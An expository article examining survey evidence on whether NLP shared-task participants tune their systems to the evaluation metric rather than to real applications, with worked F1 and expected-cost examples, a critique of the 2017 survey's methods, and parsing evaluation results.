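# Do shared-task participants tune their systems to the evaluation metric rather than to real applications? The survey evidence

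## What a shared task is and what it means to tune to its metric

A shared task is a research competition in which teams build systems for the same problem, using the same data, and the organisers rank the results by a common evaluation. Some fields call it a challenge, a competition or an evaluation campaign. The format is especially common in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle text and speech. *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues, 2017) traces the format to speech-processing evaluations that began in the United States in 1987. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2020 three major NLP conferences hosted 67 shared tasks between them.

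The ranking is based on a metric, the formula or procedure that turns a system's output into a score. Participants usually know the metric in advance, so they have a reason to build systems that score well, whether or not those systems would be useful outside the competition. How many participants do this and how much it harms the eventual users are separate questions, with different kinds of evidence for each.

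### How a shared task runs

Three long-running series show the usual pattern: SemEval (the International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation), CoNLL (the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning) and WMT (the Conference on Machine Translation).

*SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to build systems that detect polarised social-media posts in 22 languages. A polarised post expresses sharp hostility between social or political groups. The competition had three subtasks: deciding whether a post is polarised, naming the type of division (political, religious and so on), and identifying the rhetoric, such as stereotyping or vilification. Human annotators labelled about 110,000 texts, which the organisers split into 73,681 for training, 3,687 for development and 33,288 for the final test.

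Teams received the training data in September 2025 and had until January to build their systems. During that time, each participant could upload predictions for the development texts up to 999 times and see the score. In the test phase, from 10 January to 1 February 2026, teams got the texts without the labels. The organisers closed the leaderboard and counted only each participant's last upload. They allowed five uploads according to their overview paper, but three according to the POLAR Shared Task's *Important Dates and Task Phases* (2026). To stay in the official ranking, a team also had to write a paper describing its method. More than 1,000 participants signed up, and 67 teams appeared in the final results. In the first subtask, participants made 5,764 uploads during development and 267 during the test, a ratio of more than 20 to 1.

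The CoNLL 2017 task was on parsing, which means working out which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. In *CoNLL 2017 Shared Task*, Zeman, Popel and colleagues (2017) kept the test annotations hidden until after the evaluation. They made tuning an official part of the task by asking teams to use the development data to choose settings and analyse errors, but not for training proper.

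For its main translation task, WMT (2026) scheduled a shorter window of two weeks, from 18 June to 2 July, between the release of the test texts and the deadline for translations, followed by human evaluation of nearly every system.

Participants get free data, a fair comparison with other groups, a publication and, if they do well, a result to show a funding agency. Organisers do a good deal of work preparing the data, defining the evaluation and recruiting enough teams. In return, they draw many groups to a problem they care about, and the data sets remain in use for years. The file format that CoNLL devised for its tasks also became a standard in parsing research. Parra Escartín and colleagues criticise shared tasks in their 2017 paper but still credit them with speeding up the field.

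### Precision, recall and F1

Many of these competitions rank systems by F1 or a variant of it. A spam filter can illustrate how F1 combines two simpler quantities, precision and recall.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 900 of them good and 100 of them spam. The developer can run the filter at either of two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 90 | 70 |
| Spam let through | 10 | 30 |
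| Good messages blocked | 30 | 2 |
| Precision | 0.750 | 0.972 |
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.814 |

Precision is the share of blocked messages that really were spam: 90 out of 120 for A, 70 out of 72 for B. Recall is the share of all spam that the filter blocked: 90 out of 100 for A, 70 out of 100 for B. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

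which stays low if either of them is low. Setting A comes out ahead by four thousandths of a point, and a team in a competition would submit A.

Setting A sends 30 good messages to the spam folder and setting B sends only two, but B leaves 20 more pieces of spam for the user to delete by hand. A user who can't risk losing mail would readily choose B. B is also better if a lost message and a missed piece of spam are equally annoying, because it makes 32 errors against A's 40. A is better only for someone who minds a missed piece of spam more than 1.4 times as much as a lost message, and few people do.

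The reason lies in how F1 is calculated. F1 equals twice the spam blocked, divided by that same number plus all the errors, which gives 180 ÷ 220 for A and 140 ÷ 172 for B. A blocked good message and a missed piece of spam each add one to the denominator. The 870 or more good messages that arrive safely are not counted, while the 20 extra pieces of spam that A blocks count in its favor.

The organisers could have chosen F0.5, a common variant that gives precision more weight than recall. B wins on that metric, 0.902 to 0.776, so a team tuning to it would have ended up with the filter the user wanted. Tuning does harm in this example only because the metric doesn't match what the application needs.

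Competitions that cover many categories or languages often average scores across them. The polarisation task used macro-F1, the plain average of each label's F1, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Zeman and colleagues scored parsers with an F1 over grammatical relations and averaged it over 81 test files, some in languages with almost no training data. This is a sensible way to reward broad coverage, but a company that needs a parser only for German would learn little from the resulting ranking.

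### Where the metric enters development

There are at least four points where a team can let the metric decide. Most of them appear in *YEZE at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Guo and Chang, 2026), an unusually clear account of one entry in the polarisation task.

Tuning to the metric starts with the training objective. A neural network learns by reducing a quantity called the loss, and F1 is awkward to use as a loss because it jumps whenever a prediction flips from yes to no. Teams therefore look for a smoother loss that leads to a good F1. Guo and Chang compared three and kept one that penalises a missed positive more heavily the rarer the label is. If a label applies to 50 posts in 1,000, each of those posts weighs 19 times as much as it otherwise would. For the subtask on types of polarisation, this raised average macro-F1 on development data from 0.492 to 0.527. Under plain accuracy, which rare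 labels hardly affect, the same change might well have seemed to make the system worse.

Guo and Chang's final system blended the predictions of two language models. They tried a range of proportions and kept the one with the highest macro-F1 on the development set, 70% to 30%. They also tried a separate confidence cut-off for assigning each label, but the scores got worse, so they went back to a single cut-off of 0.5.

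Teams whose systems generate text can also tune by choosing among outputs. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had two commercial language models translate every text eight times each, with an instruction to improve on the previous attempt. A language model then compared candidates in pairs, and the team submitted the overall winner. Because people would do the official judging, the team tested several candidate judges against human scores from the previous year's competition and chose one that was inexpensive and among the closest to the human ranking. On English–Chinese texts, that judge found the best of eight translations only about 20% of the time, compared with roughly 12.5% for a random pick. Human evaluation therefore makes tuning harder but does not prevent it.

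Last, a team decides what to submit. Because only the final upload counts, the obvious policy is to submit whatever did best in earlier tests, separately for each language if the rules allow it. Guo and Chang instead submitted their blended system for every language to keep one consistent pipeline, and this lowered their scores in some languages. In Italian, the blended system scored 0.591 on the first subtask, while one of its two component models alone would have scored 0.662.

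In their error analysis, Guo and Chang also found a small example of the gap between score and use. They had trained a separate model for each subtask, so the system sometimes labelled a post as not polarised and then named the type of polarisation in it. Each subtask is scored separately, so the contradiction itself carries no penalty, but a content moderator acting on the output would notice it at once. Guo and Chang had tried training the subtasks jointly, but the average scores were lower, and they left fixing the contradiction for future work.

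### Three practices that are easy to confuse

Everything described so far is tuning to the metric, which means choosing a system's settings, training objective or outputs because they raise the score. This breaks no rule, and the gains can be real. Spam setting A does catch more spam, and it would still do so with next month's mail.

Overfitting to the test set means gaining points through features of one particular test set that do not recur in fresh data of the same kind. It can happen without bad intent. If a team submits 100 equally good variants of a system, and chance alone shifts each score independently by about one point (one standard deviation), the best variant will on average score about 2.5 points above its true level. That advantage vanishes on a new test set. Organisers hide labels and cap uploads largely to prevent this, and they use fresh texts for the same reason. Kocmi,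 Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used the most recent texts they could find, including news from February 2025, to reduce the chance that systems had already seen them in training. Overfitting to the development set mostly misleads the team itself, since the ranking depends on other texts.

Exploiting a metric means raising the score through a flaw in the metric without improving the output. For example, automatic translation metrics that work without a human reference translation can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, knew of this problem and specified the required language in the instructions for the language models they used as judges. They did not accuse any team of exploiting the flaw.

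In a case from the same ranking that is harder to classify, some participants trained their systems using the organisers' own automatic judging method as the reward. Kocmi and colleagues warned that optimising for the ranking metrics can inflate scores beyond a system's real ability. Whether such a team was tuning or exploiting the metric depends on whether its translations improved, and someone has to read them to find out, because the training may have inflated the score.

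The main survey on the subject asked participants whether they tend to tune their systems "towards the evaluation metrics" rather than towards the real-world application, and 66% leaned towards yes. The question covered only tuning, so a yes doesn't mean that a participant admitted to overfitting, let alone to exploiting a flaw.

### Where the worry came from

The survey grew out of a 2017 paper by Parra Escartín and colleagues for the first workshop on ethics in NLP. The paper listed potential "gaming the system" among the problems that competition might cause in research, along with secrecy about methods, silence about negative results, organisers entering their own competitions, teams withdrawing for fear of a low rank, and rich laboratories outspending poor ones.

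The passage under this phrase describes ordinary tuning, although the phrase suggests cheating. Teams want to win and the metric determines who wins, so many teams will adjust their systems to the metric without asking whether the result is the best way to solve the problem. The winning systems may then not be the best ones to use in practice. The paper has no figures on how often this happens and names no competition where it did. It makes a related but different observation, that the best settings from one shared task often fail to carry over to new data, even for the same pair of languages. That could be a sign of overfitting, or the data sets could just be different.

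The argument is a version of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The spam filter fits the law only loosely, since F1 was a poor guide to that user's needs before anyone tuned to it. In a real competition, the metric can be somewhat flawed from the start, and teams can make it a worse measure by tuning to it. Determining how much each contributes requires evidence from outside the leaderboard.

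Parra Escartín and colleagues did not claim to have that evidence. They proposed to start by asking researchers about their experience, and opened an online questionnaire on 4 April 2017, the day of the workshop.

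## The 2017 survey of language-technology researchers

The questionnaire closed on 30 June 2017, and the results were published in 2021. The answers describe how people in language technology worked before large language models became the usual starting point for a system, so they do not show how today's shared-task participants work.

### How the researchers ran it

Parra Escartín and colleagues ran an online survey of 30 questions, 27 of them compulsory. Some were about taking part in shared tasks and others about organising them, and most had a box for comments. Two independent reviewers checked a draft for ambiguous wording. The survey was anonymous, which the team hoped would encourage frank answers. They cite earlier research in which people were more honest online, particularly when delivering bad news.

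The team advertised for respondents on mailing lists and social media and relied on snowball sampling, in which people who receive an invitation pass it on to others they know. One invitation is still in the archive of a mailing list for machine-translation researchers. In it, Parra Escartín, Lynn and Moorkens (2017) remind readers that many will have taken part in WMT's yearly tasks or organised them, link to the team's earlier paper setting out its ethical concerns, and encourage everyone to share the form with colleagues.

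Of the 176 people who started the form, one did not consent, and the form ended early for eight who did not know what a shared task was. That left 167 respondents. According to the article, 133 of them had taken part in a shared task, nine had not, and five had considered it but pulled out. These numbers add up to only 147. The "nine" may be missing a digit, since 29 would bring the total to 167. The team counts the 133 and the five who pulled out, 138 people, as having some experience of taking part.

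Of the 138, 80% had entered at least two shared tasks and 34% at least five. They could tick every competition they had entered, and 46% ticked WMT, 38% SemEval and 23% CoNLL. The WMT figure appears to be the sum of two boxes, 25% for the translation task and 20% for WMT's other tasks. If so, it double-counts anyone who ticked both, and the share who had entered WMT was somewhat lower. Of the 167 respondents, 65 had organised a competition.

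### The statement and the answers

Respondents rated the statement "As a participant, I tend to tune my system towards the evaluation metrics rather ..." on a four-point scale from Never to Always. The Always side of the scale received 66% of the answers, including 40% at Always itself. That leaves 26% at the point next to Always and 34% at the two points on the Never side.

The text of the article gives no count of answers for this item. If all 138 people with some experience of taking part answered it, the percentages correspond to these numbers:

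| Answer | Share | People, if 138 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 40% | 55 |
| The unlabelled point next to Always | 26% | 36 |
| The two points on the Never side | 34% | 47 |

The figure of 138 is an assumption, because the form lost answers to other questions. Because of a glitch, only 89 people answered a question on whether a lack of replicability is a problem. Eighteen of the 167 respondents skipped a question about authorship that the team had meant to make compulsory.

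### How to read "Always"

Google Forms let the team label only the two ends of the scale, so, as Parra Escartín and colleagues acknowledge, each respondent had to decide whether an intermediate point meant "seldom", "sometimes" or "often". The scale also had no midpoint, so someone who tunes to the metric in about half of their entries had to round up or down. The 66% is therefore the share of respondents who put themselves in the upper half of the scale, and some of them may tune to the metric only occasionally.

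Scales with labels only at the ends also attract more extreme answers than scales with a label on every point. *The effect of labeling and numbering of response scales* (Moors et al., 2014) reported this result after testing five versions of the question format on a random sample of 5,351 household-panel members. Some of the 40% might have chosen "usually" if the form had offered it.

This is unlikely to account for most of the 40%, because other items with the same kind of scale drew far fewer extreme answers. 79% of respondents chose one of the middle points when asked whether teams share enough information about their systems, and 82% did when asked whether the time for training systems is too tight. On tuning, at least 40% chose an end point, and more did if anyone chose Never.

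The words "always" and "never" have the advantage of meaning much the same to everybody. DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, reviewed the research on scale design and found that fixed reference points of this kind improve measurement. But the statement already contains a frequency, "I tend to". A person who tunes to the metric nine times out of ten does tend to do it, and could tick Always to mean that the statement is entirely true of them.

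Elsewhere in the survey, some respondents read the Never–Always scale as a measure of agreement. When asked whether organisers should be allowed to enter their own tasks, they commented on how strongly they agreed or disagreed. Parra Escartín and colleagues take the label "Always" literally when they write that 40% report always tuning to the metric. It is safer to say that 40% chose the most affirmative answer available.

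People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. DeCastellarnau found good evidence of this for agree–disagree questions, which are similar to the survey's first-person statements with a scale beneath them. The team worded its statements affirmatively where it could, to avoid confusing people, so any such tendency would have raised the 66% figure. But the effect can't have been overwhelming, because 66% of respondents leaned towards Never on another statement, which said that the organisers had made clear whether the people who annotated the data could also compete.

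The comments on the annotator item revealed a different weakness, which was that many respondents were unsure whether anyone had told them and the form had no "not sure" option. Parra Escartín and colleagues say that the item would have benefited from one. They don't say this about the tuning item, but participants who had never thought about the application had to choose an answer there too. It is uncertain whether the extra option would have produced better data. DeCastellarnau's review found mixed evidence, and several of the researchers it covers argue that offering a "don't know" option leads to less complete and less valid answers.

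The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The tuning statement came directly after one about whether success in shared tasks is important for future funding, so respondents had just been thinking about winning. The team suspected an order effect elsewhere in the survey. Respondents answered favourably when asked early on whether tasks were clear and transparent, but later answers seemed to contradict this, possibly because people had not yet thought through their experience in detail when they answered the early question.

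### What respondents may have meant by tuning

In the statistical translation systems that dominated the field until about 2016, "tuning" was a routine step in which software adjusted the weights of a system's components to get the highest possible metric score on development data. A WMT participant who understood the word this way would tick Always because the procedure required a metric. A researcher from another field might take "tuning" to mean a general attitude to the project and also tick Always. The two answers would look identical in the results, although only the second has much to do with neglecting users.

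The team did not define "real world application" either. A parser, for example, might go into a search engine or a grammar checker, or it might remain a research tool. Some respondents commented that a real-life application is hard to define for certain tasks. For someone who could not name one, "Always" may have been the only sensible answer, and it would not imply that any user got a worse system.

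The most serious difficulty is the phrase "rather than", which presents two aims as alternatives when they may coincide. In the spam-filter example, a competition that ranked filters by F0.5 would lead a team to the setting the user wanted. Two members of that team could honestly give opposite answers, one ticking Always because they based every choice on the metric, and the other ticking Never because they did not put the metric ahead of the user.

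A real mismatch can also be harmless. A company might enter the version of its system that scores best and sell its customers a different one, and its engineers would truthfully tick "Always". So the 66% can't be read as the share of participants whose systems were worse for real users, and the 34% may well include people who followed the metric closely and thought it a good guide to the application.

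The team would have learned more by asking participants about one recent entry. They could have asked whether participants had to choose between two versions of the system, whether they submitted the one with the higher score, and whether they would have given a user the other one. Guo and Chang, who accepted contradictory labels to get a better average score, could easily have answered these questions.

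The percentages also count people, not submissions, and confusing the two has caused trouble in surveys of research conduct. In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) asked German psychologists about research practices that are poor but not necessarily fraudulent. They multiplied the share of people who had ever used a practice by how often those people repeated it. The resulting estimates were orders of magnitude lower than an often-cited earlier survey had suggested.

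This problem affects the tuning item less, because its scale at least measured frequency. If the four points stood for none, one third, two thirds and all of a person's entries, and everyone had entered the same number of tasks, between 57% and 69% of entries would have been tuned to the metric. The lower figure assumes that everyone in the 34% chose Never, and the higher figure assumes that none of them did. The even spacing is a guess, but no plausible spacing would make the practice rare among these respondents.

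### Chance and self-selection

If the 138 had been a random sample of all shared-task participants, the usual formula would give the range within which chance could have moved the result. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters and survey researchers in the United States, sets out the formula in AAPOR's *Guidance on Reporting Precision for Nonprobability Samples* (2016). For a share p and n answers, the 95% margin of error is

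1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With p = 0.66 and n = 138, the square root is 0.040 and the margin is 0.079, or about 8 points either way. For the 40% at Always, the margin is 0.082, also about 8 points. The ranges are 58% to 74% for leaning towards yes and 32% to 48% for Always. If only 89 people had answered this item, as with the replicability question, both margins would be about 10 points.

The 8-point margin is probably too small even as a measure of chance alone. The formula assumes that answers are independent, but an invitation passed between colleagues brings in people who work together and share habits. If respondents came in groups of four from the same laboratory, with a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues' answers, the variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as large, and the margin on the 66% would be 10 points.

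Parra Escartín and colleagues published no margin of error. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) would support that choice, since it allows a measure of precision for a survey of volunteers only with a detailed account of the model and assumptions behind it. Their argument that the results are valid is weaker. They cite a textbook minimum of 30 responses and reason that they received more than five times that number. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct any bias in who chose to reply.

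That second problem can easily outweigh the first. The odds of tuning to the metric in the sample equal the odds among all participants multiplied by the ratio of tuners' response rate to non-tuners'. The odds in the sample are 66 to 34, or 1.94. If tuners were twice as likely to reply, the odds among all participants would be 0.97, a share of 49%. If they were half as likely to reply, the share would be 80%. Both values are well outside the 8-point margin, and the survey provides no information about the actual ratio.

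The *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker et al., 2010) gives some idea of how large such errors are. It cites a comparison of surveys with known benchmark figures for the general public, in which a random telephone sample was off by 4.5% on average and six online panels of volunteers were off by between 5% and 12%. The report adds that self-selection is a particular risk when people learn the topic in advance and the topic is related to how volunteers differ from other people. The 2017 invitation named the topic and linked to a paper about possible problems with shared tasks.

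Readers who recognised themselves in that paper's passage on tuning for the score had an extra reason to respond, and others may have got the idea from the link. Both effects would make the 66% too high.

The large number of machine-translation researchers in the sample probably also raised the share who leaned towards yes. In the 2021 article, Parra Escartín and colleagues write that many researchers would admit to tuning towards BLEU, the standard automatic score for translations at the time, despite its known faults. The article's text does not break down the tuning answers by field, but an invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 80% of the WMT participants and 54% of everyone else leaned towards yes. WMT participants made up 46% of the sample, so the sample average would be 66%. If only 20% of all shared-task participants had WMT experience, the average for all participants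 would be 59%.

The survey may have understated concern that shared tasks draw attention away from real uses. Enthusiasts for shared tasks may have taken part to defend them, and people who had organised one may have been reluctant to criticise the format in this way. But given what is known about the recruitment, the survey seems more likely to have overstated the concern than understated it.

Social desirability, the wish to make a good impression, would normally lower a figure like this. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, emailed a survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities and gave some of them an incentive to tell the truth. Those with the incentive admitted to more questionable practices, and the increase was greater for practices that respondents found harder to defend. An ordinary anonymous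 form, such as the 2017 survey, would presumably miss some of these admissions.

Participants probably didn't underreport tuning by much, because they didn't regard it as hard to defend. Most comments on the item came from people who had ticked "Always" and were explaining why. Tuning for the score is also a sign of competence in a competition, so a few respondents may have exaggerated how single-mindedly they did it.

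### Positive results and general satisfaction

Respondents used the same scale to rate their tendency "to report positive rather than negative results", and 70% leaned towards Always. This item has some of the same faults, including the "rather than" wording. A team can report both kinds of result, and some respondents commented that they did. The four-point gap between the two items is about six people out of 138, too few to show that one habit was more common than the other.

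If the same people answered both items, at least 36% of them leaned towards yes on both, because 66 and 70 add up to 36 more than 100. The overlap could be as high as 66%. Researchers often criticise leaving out negative results, so the fact that 70% admitted to it is a modest sign that the anonymous form encouraged frankness.

The 70% also makes the 66% harder to check against published work. Suppose a team builds two versions of a system, one that scores higher and one that would suit users better, and submits the first. An outsider could learn about the choice only if the team described the second version. Most participants leaned towards reporting what had worked, and a lower-scoring version would usually look like a failed attempt.

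These habits do not seem to have turned most respondents against shared tasks, since 62.2% agreed that they were satisfied with how the tasks are organised. That figure includes organisers and newcomers as well as participants. Agreement was also weaker than the figure suggests, because some of those who agreed added that there was room for improvement, and others said that they knew too little to judge.

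Even so, a fair number of the satisfied respondents must have tuned to the metric. If all 167 answered the question on satisfaction, about 104 were satisfied. On tuning, 91 leaned towards yes, so at least 28 people were in both groups.

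## The reasons participants gave, and how far they hold

There is very little evidence about why participants tuned to the metric. Parra Escartín and colleagues summarise the comments on the tuning item in three sentences and quote none. They report 13 comments, which could be all the comments on the item or only those defending the answer "Always". Even if all 13 came from people who ticked "Always", about three quarters of those who chose that answer left no explanation. By comparison, a question about whether organisers should be allowed to compete in their own tasks drew 43 comments.

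Many of the commenters wrote that they enter shared tasks to do well or to win, so they have to tune to the metric. Some wrote that a real-life application is hard to define for some tasks. One could go further and argue that the metric defines the task, so tuning to it is doing the task. The published summary does not attribute this view to any respondent, but anyone who equates doing well with scoring well comes close to assuming it.

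### Entering to win

One reason participants gave for tuning is that the metric determines the rank, so anyone who wants a high rank has to tune to it. Small gains can matter. *The 2018 Shared Task on Extrinsic Parser Evaluation* (Fares, Oepen and colleagues, 2018) ranked 16 teams by how well their parsers worked inside other programs, and the winner would have come fifth if it had scored half a point lower out of 100.

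The premise that people enter to win has less support. Of the 54 people who commented on good experiences, most mentioned the exchange of ideas, techniques and resources, and several valued the chance to learn a new field quickly. Two respondents thought shared tasks shouldn't be seen as competitions at all, and others complained about participants who take the contest too seriously. These people may still have tuned to the metric as much as everyone else. Someone who enters to learn also needs to measure whether a change helped, and the official metric is the obvious one to use.

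Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing Is Caring*, object that participants' wish to win doesn't determine the purpose of a shared task. They regard advancing research as the main goal and competition as a way to attract teams. They share the worry that tuning to one data set and one metric can cause the wrong method to rank first. They add that teams may be reluctant to report ad hoc fixes, such as fitting a system to peculiarities of the annotation, in which case others can't tell what raised the score.

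Participants could accept all of this and still say that they have to tune to win. That explains why they tune, but it gives no reason to think that tuning benefits the field or anyone who later uses the systems.

Nissim and colleagues propose a main "public track" in which teams may use any code, data or trained models, provided that everyone can freely obtain them afterwards. Other researchers could then run a team's system on new data and see whether the team had fitted it too closely to the competition. A secondary track would take entries from teams that can't share, including many companies. In their review of about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016, around 20% of teams had at least one member from a company.

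Sharing systems should work well against overfitting to the test set, but less well against a poor metric. Suppose a researcher downloads the spam filter at setting A, which had the higher F1 but lost 30 good messages, and tries it on next month's mail. If the researcher also uses F1, the filter will probably score as well as before, and the problem will show only when someone counts the lost messages. Sharing the filter at least makes that count possible, whereas a leaderboard entry usually gives only the score.

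### Funding and the fixation on rank

One obvious reason to want to win is that a good result can impress a funding agency. Parra Escartín and colleagues (2017) pointed out that poor performance can also threaten a whole field, citing the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation, which devastated research funding for the field in the United States.

The survey gives this explanation only modest support. Of the respondents, 29% strongly agreed or strongly disagreed that success in a shared task is important for the future funding of their research, and they split equally between the two. Comments from respondents in the middle of the scale suggest that a good result helps but is not crucial.

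If the same people answered this item and the one on tuning, about 15% strongly agreed that success matters for funding and 40% ticked Always on tuning, so at least a quarter ticked Always without strongly agreeing about funding. Some of them may have cared about reputation or enjoyed competing. Later surveys of medical-imaging competitions included direct questions about both motives. One respondent who strongly agreed about funding worried that participants then concentrate on high scores instead of exploring new ideas.

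Organisers and participants raised the same worry in June 2019 at the SemEval workshop in Minneapolis. One attendee, Pedersen (2019), summarised the discussions in an email, *SemEval discussions at NAACL 2019*, and called the summary "somewhat imperfect". According to the summary, people said that some participants, perhaps many, care more about their overall rank than about understanding the problem, and they discussed at several points how to get away from "the obsession with the leaderboard".

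Rank also affected whether teams wrote up their systems. Pedersen estimated informally that only about half of SemEval teams submitted a paper, and attendees suggested that teams with disappointing results might see no point in writing one. Nissim and colleagues had found that about 91% did in their broader sample. The two figures may not count the same teams, since SemEval also had participants who never told the organisers who they were.

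The attendees suggested that SemEval award a prize for the best analysis, require a paper from every team on the leaderboard, or hold back the scores until teams had submitted their papers. Holding back the scores would probably have changed the papers most, because a team that doesn't know its rank can't build its paper around it. If papers were compulsory, some teams would stay away.

In 2019, SemEval advised authors to write more about results and analysis and less about rankings, but advice alone was apparently not enough. In 2020, it gave a best-paper award that required strong analysis and did not have to go to the highest-scoring system, and it was still giving such an award in 2025. The 2026 polarisation task required participants to write a paper to stay in the official ranking. Naseem and colleagues also ran a writing tutorial for junior researchers, which addressed another concern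 from 2019, that newcomers did not know what such a paper should contain.

These measures encourage teams to explain their systems but give them little reason to build different ones, since the metric still determines who comes first.

### Whether the metric defines the task

The scoring rule is the only thing the organisers supply that defines exactly what counts as a better system. On this view, a team that raises its score is doing what the organisers asked, and it makes no sense to accuse the team of neglecting something else.

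This is a fair account of how to decide who won. Several respondents complained about organisers who had changed the metric in the middle of a shared task. Their complaint is understandable, because the teams had worked toward one metric and then had to switch to another, and the announced metric is part of the agreement between organisers and participants.

The idea that a metric defines its task is a much less convincing account of the problem that teams are trying to solve. The 2018 CoNLL parsing task had three official metrics. The labelled attachment score (LAS) measures how often a parser links a word to the right governing word and names the relation correctly. The second metric added a check on grammatical features, and the third added a check on dictionary forms. In the English results that Fares and colleagues compiled, one team led on LAS and on the metric with dictionary forms,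 while another led on the metric with grammatical features. If a metric defined its task, the organisers would have run three tasks with the same parsers and texts. It is more natural to say that they ran one task and measured success in three imperfect ways.

The familiar criticism of BLEU would also be meaningless if translating well just meant getting a high BLEU score.

In *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) define an application as a specific scenario of use, which determines the relevant data and the right metric, and a task as a group of closely related applications. Speaker verification, for example, is the task of deciding whether two recordings contain the same person's voice. In a forensic case, a false match may be much worse than a missed one. For someone searching recordings for a particular speaker, a missed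 match may be worse. These two applications need different metrics although they belong to the same task.

### Tasks with no single application

The respondents who said that an application is hard to define had a better argument. A team can't tune a system for real use without knowing what the use is and which errors matter in it. If nobody can specify these, the metric may be the only target the team has.

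Parsing is a good test because a parser usually supplies information to another program, and LAS gives every word the same weight regardless of what that program needs.

*How Important is Syntactic Parsing Accuracy?* (Gómez-Rodríguez, Alonso-Alonso and Vilares, 2017) tested parsers in a program that decides whether a review is positive or negative. The program adds up the positive and negative words and uses the parse to adjust the total. For example, "huge" strengthens the negative word in "huge problems" but is probably praise in "it is huge".

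They plugged four parsers into this program, with LAS ranging from 88.4% to 91.8%. On 2,000 film reviews, the program made the correct decision 72.75% of the time with the least accurate parser and 72.00% with the most accurate. Without any grammatical rules, it was correct 68.05% of the time, so parsing helped. But the team found no statistically significant difference between the parsers on any of three collections of reviews. A test of this size could have missed a difference of a point or so, but there was no sign that a better LAS led to better decisions.

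The parsers differed far more in speed. On a set of short reviews, the least accurate parser took 4 seconds, the most accurate took 40, and another took 97. A company with millions of reviews to process would have good reason to choose the parser with the lowest LAS.

Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest some explanations. The links that matter most here, such as the one between "not" and the word it negates, tend to be short and easy to find. A long review also expresses its opinion more than once, so one bad parse may do no harm. The program treats several kinds of modifier alike, so a parser that confuses them loses points on LAS without affecting the result. When the team trained one parser on less data, better parsing improved the decisions about reviews only until LAS reached about 83% to 85%.

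That result is for one application. Fares and colleagues scored parsers in three applications: extracting events from biology papers, working out which words a negation applies to, and identifying opinions and who holds them. The table gives the F1 scores of three of the parsers.

| Parser | Biological events | Negation | Opinions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDPipe-Future | 49.66 | 58.45 | 60.46 | 56.19 |
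| TurkuNLP-18 | 46.75 | 59.74 | 61.10 | 55.86 |
| Uppsala-18 | 49.68 | 53.74 | 63.14 | 55.52 |

UDPipe-Future won overall without coming first in any of the three applications. Uppsala-18 was the best parser for opinions and the worst for negation. TurkuNLP-18 tied for first on negation but came twelfth of 16 on biological events.

Fares and colleagues also compared the rankings of the nine parsers whose results they could match across the two competitions. The rankings for events and negation correlated at −0.41, meaning that parsers good at one tended to be worse at the other, but with only nine parsers this could easily be due to chance. LAS correlated at 0.75 with the ranking for opinions but only 0.05 with the ranking for negation.

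The parsing metrics were a better guide to a parser's general usefulness than to its usefulness in a single application. A parser's average rank on them had a correlation of 0.68 with its average rank across the three applications, and of 0.33 to 0.55 with its rank in each one. A developer who doesn't yet know what the parser will be used for could reasonably start with the official ranking, but one who does know should test a few parsers in the actual program.

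Parsing has no single application, but researchers can still measure how useful a parser is. Fares and colleagues did so three times. At least one respondent to the 2017 survey praised a similar effort, a Dutch task that supplied data for testing systems in a further application.

However, this takes a lot of work. The organisers had to retrain all three programs for every parser, and for negation alone they tried about 6,400 combinations of settings each time. They wrote that another round may feel unlikely "just now".

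Scoring by application can also introduce new flaws. The parser that tied with TurkuNLP-18 on negation had the lowest LAS of any team that scored above zero. It had split 1,089 sentences into more than 2,000 pieces, and the scoring program compared its output with shortened, easier answers. Fares and colleagues call this an unwarranted reward. They don't suggest that the team did it on purpose, but a team that noticed the flaw could have exploited it.

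### Deriving a metric from a use

Ferrer and colleagues recommend keeping one or perhaps a few applications in mind and deriving the metric from them. They admit that this may seem too restrictive for academic papers, but argue that without any application, researchers have no scenario to guide their decisions and may end up with a system that suits nobody.

For systems that choose between categories, they recommend a metric called expected cost. The organiser assigns a cost to each kind of error, and the metric is the average cost per decision. The spam filter shows what difference this can make. Suppose a user minds a lost message five times as much as a missed piece of spam. The costs per 1,000 messages are:

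- setting A: 5 × 30 + 10 = 160
- setting B: 5 × 2 + 30 = 40
- no filter at all: 100, one for each piece of spam

Ferrer and colleagues also advise dividing the result by the cost of the best system that ignores its input, which here is one that lets everything through. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means the system is no better than having no filter. Setting A scores 1.6 and setting B scores 0.4, so setting A, which narrowly won on F1, would be worse for this user than no filter. A team tuning to expected cost would have chosen B without thinking about the user, because the organisers had already considered the user's needs.

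Choosing how much each type of error should count is difficult because a metric that suits one user may mislead another. A competition on negation alone, for example, would have picked the wrong parser for biology papers. Organisers who want to attract many teams understandably prefer a metric that doesn't favour any particular use.

If the application really is unknown, Ferrer and colleagues suggest asking systems for probabilities instead of decisions. Each user can then apply their own costs. For speaker verification, the best rule is to declare a match when its probability exceeds

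cost of a false match ÷ (cost of a false match + cost of a missed match).

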